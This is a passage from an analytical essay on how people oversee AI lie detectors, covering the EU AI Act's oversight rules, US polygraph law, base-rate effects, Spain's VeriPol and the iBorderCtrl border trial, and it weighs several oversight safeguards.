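
### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text). Providers must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no threshold for effectiveness, such as a minimum share of wrong flags that people must catch.

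The high-risk list includes polygraphs and similar tools that police and migration authorities use. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of software that judges a suspect's credibility from facial micro-expressions. It also classes as high-risk a tool that helps police assess a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements, which is closer to a text-based detector. The Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page describes an officer who interviews a traveller while a system analyses the answers and supplies a "supplementary credibility indicator". Software that only transcribes the interview is outside this category.

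These examples may change, since the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, described the Commission's classification guidelines as drafts in July 2026. A listed tool is lawful only if other EU or national law permits its use. Both entries concern public authorities, so they don't cover a private person who pays 5p for a prediction of whether a stranger is lying about their weekend plans.

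These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A border force that deploys a lie detector in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

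Organisations that use AI already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. They argue that this focus does not adequately address system design and context of use, which also cause the bias. The experiments support their point about design, since the timing of a flag alone changed how much people relied on it.

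The U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie detector test, and from using or inquiring about the results of one. Government employers are exempt. The regulations in the eCFR's *Title 29*, current to August 2026, allow private employers to use polygraphs in a few circumstances but don't allow them to use any other kind of lie detector.

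It is unclear whether that ban covers a program that reads an applicant's written answers. The definition of a lie detector includes any "similar device" used to give an opinion on someone's honesty, which seems broad enough to cover one. But the regulations exclude written and oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", and don't mention AI analysis of text.

### When few people lie

Interpreting a flag correctly, as Article 14 expects of overseers, is harder than it looks. Half of the statements in the £0.05 experiment were lies, and at a border or an insurer the share is probably far lower. Suppose that 5% of people lie and that the tool keeps the error rates von Schenk and colleagues measured, flagging 81% of lies and 47% of true statements. Among 1,000 people, the flags would fall like this:

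| | Flag: "lie" | Flag: "truth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest people | 447 | 503 | 950 |
| Total | 487 | 513 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 487 lie flags are right, so a flag raises the chance that someone is lying from 5% to about 8%.

Suppose a user knows that the tool was 67% accurate when tested. She can still make two mistakes. She may expect the same accuracy where she uses it, although it has fallen to 54% there because nearly all the statements are true and the tool is bad at judging true statements. Or she may think that a flagged person is 67% likely to be lying. Correcting the first mistake doesn't correct the second, since someone who knows that the accuracy is 54% can still think that a flagged person is 54% likely to be lying. She could make either mistake even if her stated belief about the tool's accuracy were perfectly calibrated.

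| Share of people who lie | Tool's accuracy | Lie flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 20% | 59% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 8% |
| 1% | 53% | 2% |

The judges who ignored lie flags relied too little on the tool when half the statements were lies. If only 5% of people were liars, ignoring the flags would be sound, because a judge who believed everyone would be right 95% of the time, though she would catch no liars. Buyers who accused after 85% of lie flags, as they did in the experiment, would do great damage, accusing about 380 honest people to catch 34 liars. They might well be more careful if they knew that lies were rare. Still, the finding that people in laboratories rely too little on lie detectors is no reason to dismiss the concern in the AI Act that officers will rely on them too much.

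### False robbery reports in Spain

The Spanish National Police used VeriPol, a text-based lie detector, for about six years. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) developed it with the force to estimate from the wording of a robbery report whether the report is false. The estimate was meant to help investigators decide, and officers did not have to treat it as a verdict. In a pilot in June 2017, they questioned people again if VeriPol gave their reports a high probability of being false.

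Best Practice AI, which collects examples of AI in use, gives the results of that pilot. In one week, police in Murcia and Málaga detected 64 false reports and closed the cases. In earlier years they had averaged about 15 between them for the whole of June. After the further questioning, police closed around 83% of the cases.

This apparently very high precision may be overstated, because the officers who questioned people had already seen the flag, and a closed case is not independent proof of a lie. Some honest victims may have dropped a complaint about a stolen phone once the police began treating them as suspects. The comparison with earlier years also doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, since officers in a trial of a lie detector would presumably pay more attention to false reports than usual.

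The share of false reports matters here too. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* cites official statistics showing that one in 25 robbery reports (4%) was false in 2015, though VeriPol's researchers argued that the true share was higher. The police claimed an accuracy of more than 90%. If a tool were right about 90% of false reports and 90% of true ones, and 4% of reports were false, only 27% of its flags would be right. For 83% of its flags to be right, more than a third of all robbery reports would have to be false. VeriPol may have done better than this by flagging only the most suspicious reports, and the official statistics may have missed most of the lies. But it is hard to rule out that some of the closed cases were real robberies.

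Spain's National Police stopped using VeriPol in October 2024. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), the Interior Ministry's reason was that the tool lacks validity in judicial proceedings. An officer who believed a flag would have needed other evidence in court.

### A virtual border guard

iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that tested a lie detector for travellers. An animated officer interviewed people through their own webcams before the trip, and software looked for signs of lying in their faces. At the border, a guard scanned a code and saw a score on a tablet. The EU's research database, in CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, describes the resulting risk classification as support for the guard's decision.

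In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a journalist tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four of her answers false. The Hungarian officer who assessed her results told her the system had recommended further checks, but nobody carried them out. She learned the system's conclusions only by filing a data access request.

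Her result is roughly what one should expect. The developers reported 75% accuracy from a test on 32 people. If the software is right about 75% of honest answers, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions will get four false flags on average. If the errors are also unrelated to one another, only one honest traveller in a hundred will get through without any. (The 75% may describe whole interviews rather than single answers, and with 32 people it is a very rough figure either way.)

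In her case the officer kept a false alarm from having consequences, as oversight is supposed to do, but we don't know why. The officer may have thought the score was wrong, or may have skipped the checks because the trial was voluntary. An officer who always ignored the tablet would have treated her the same way, and would also have let through anyone the software had caught.

### Should users know the accuracy?

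Disclosing a system's accuracy has the best experimental support of the common proposals. It made people rely less on a very poor game-show adviser and more on a good detector of fake reviews. It is also cheap and helps meet Article 14's requirement that overseers understand a system's limits.

The main argument against giving people a single accuracy percentage is that it has too little effect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people who saw one still underused the best adviser, and in other experiments people responded far too similarly to high and low percentages. The percentage may also be wrong for the setting where people use the tool, as the 5% example shows.

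A more useful notice for a border post would be "of every 100 people this tool flags here, about 8 are lying", because the officer has to judge whether a flagged traveller is lying. Lai and Tan's experiment gives some reason to think that such wording would help, since people followed the tool less when they were told what 50% accuracy means. But working out the figure requires knowing what share of travellers lie, which usually nobody knows. The Spanish dispute over false reports suggests that estimates can vary widely. An honest notice would therefore need a range, perhaps "between 2 and 30", and nobody seems to have tested how people respond to that.

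### Should looking be optional?

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the tool in a particular situation. Letting them choose whether to see its predictions at all goes further, and allows people with good information of their own to rely on that instead.

The £0.05 experiment speaks against it, though not loudly. The treatments compare like this:

| Treatment | Accuracy | Honest authors accused, of 510 judgements |
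|---|---|---|
| No tool | 46.5% | 58 |
| Everyone sees a flag | 56.5% | 61 |
| Flag available for 5p | 50.8% | 79 |

Judges who could choose whether to buy the AI's prediction were less accurate as a group than judges who all saw a flag, and they accused honest people more often. However, neither difference is statistically significant, and the comparison mixes the effect of having a choice with the effect of having to pay, whereas a police force would not charge its officers for each flag.

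A better argument for optional use is that an officer who consults the tool only about people she already suspects changes the mix of people it judges. If one in three of her suspects is lying, 46% of lie flags will be right instead of 8%. This works only if her suspicions are better than guesses. The unaided judges' suspicions were not, since 41% of the writers they accused had lied, compared with half of all the writers. An officer who has a passport and a hotel booking to check could do better, but her employer would have to show that she does.

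Optional use may also be unfair to travellers, because their chance of being assessed by a machine depends on which officer is at the desk.

### Should people commit to a judgement first?

An organisation could require officers to record their own opinion before the flag appears, so that the flag can't influence it. Without this record, nobody can tell an officer who agreed with the flag from one who deferred to it. A supervisor can also use the record to count the decisions that the tool changed and, in cases where the truth comes out later, check whether the changes were improvements.

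The drawback is that people are reluctant to change what they have written. For example, the *Golden Balls* viewers gained much less from flags shown after the video than from flags shown before it.

Committing to a judgment before seeing the tool's prediction protects people from a bad tool but reduces the benefit of a good one. I think the protection matters more where lies are rare and nobody has tested the tool on local cases. In both deployments, the tool came first. The Spanish officers questioned people whom VeriPol had already marked as suspicious, and the animated officer interviewed travellers before the guard met them. The border guard could easily have asked a few questions before scanning the code.

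### Should an accusation need other evidence?

A stricter rule would forbid any accusation that rests on a flag alone. For polygraphs, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of exemptions* already bars employers who test staff while investigating a loss from dismissing or punishing anyone because of the results "without additional supporting evidence". The AI Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for lie detectors.

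Checking a claim against independent evidence can do more to identify a liar than the tool's flag does. If 5% of people lie, the tool flags about 11 honest people for every liar, so further evidence must be 11 times as likely to turn up against a liar as against an honest person before a flagged person is as likely to be lying as telling the truth. Suppose an insurer phones the garage named in a claim, and the garage has no record of the car for 19 in 20 liars and 1 in 20 honest customers. A missing record raises the chance of a lie from 5% to 50%, whereas a flag alone raises it to about 8%. If the tool has also flagged the claim, and its errors are unrelated to the garage's, the chance is 63%.

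The tool could still help to decide whom to check. An insurer that checks claims at random finds one liar in every 20, compared with one in about 12 if it checks only flagged claims.

The rule slows decisions and lets liars who leave no evidence get away. It also does nothing for the 447 honest people in every thousand who are asked extra questions because of a flag, even if nobody accuses them. The extra evidence may not be independent of the flag either. If someone confesses or withdraws a complaint after an officer has said "the computer thinks you are lying", that is partly a result of the flag. It would be safer if the person making the check did not know what the tool predicted. The American rule is also less strict than it sounds, because evidence that the employer needed before asking for the test can count as the additional evidence. That is reasonable if the earlier evidence was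 strong, but it means that a failed test can change the decision without anyone looking further.

No experiment has tested this rule on users of AI lie detectors. I would still rank it above the other three because under those, a person decides from the same text as the tool, and people have shown little ability to extract more information from that text than the tool does.

### Officers are not volunteers

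Almost all the evidence on how people use AI lie detectors comes from students and paid online volunteers. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how police or border officers respond to an AI lie detector's flags. Border guards from Hungary, Latvia and Greece took part in the iBorderCtrl pilots. CORDIS mentions "very interesting and promising results" but gives no figures on how often the guards followed a score or whether they were right to.

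Volunteers are probably reasonable substitutes for officers where human ability limits oversight. Bond and DePaulo found that experienced judges of deception were no more accurate than inexperienced ones, so there is little reason to expect officers to spot a tool's mistakes from a text alone. Officers can also misread "67% accurate", as volunteers can.

Officers might consult and follow a lie detector more or less often than judges did in the £0.05 experiment. A judge spent about four minutes on the whole study, read one statement and had no further contact with its author. An officer sees many cases, has documents to compare and may have to defend a decision to a superior. Officers would ignore the tool more if they are confident in their own skill, as professionals who assess credibility tend to be, because confident people resisted advice in several experiments. The risk of blame would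 make them follow it more. An officer who overrules a flag and lets a smuggler through has her mistake on record, whereas one who follows a false flag can blame the machine, and the honest traveller may never learn what happened. I don't know which effect would be stronger, and the answer may differ between two police forces with the same software.

A force could test how such a tool affects officers' judgement before relying on it. It could run the software on every interview, show officers the flag in a random half of cases, and have them record their own judgement. To know who was lying, it could send through some travellers with invented stories, but few enough that officers didn't start expecting them.
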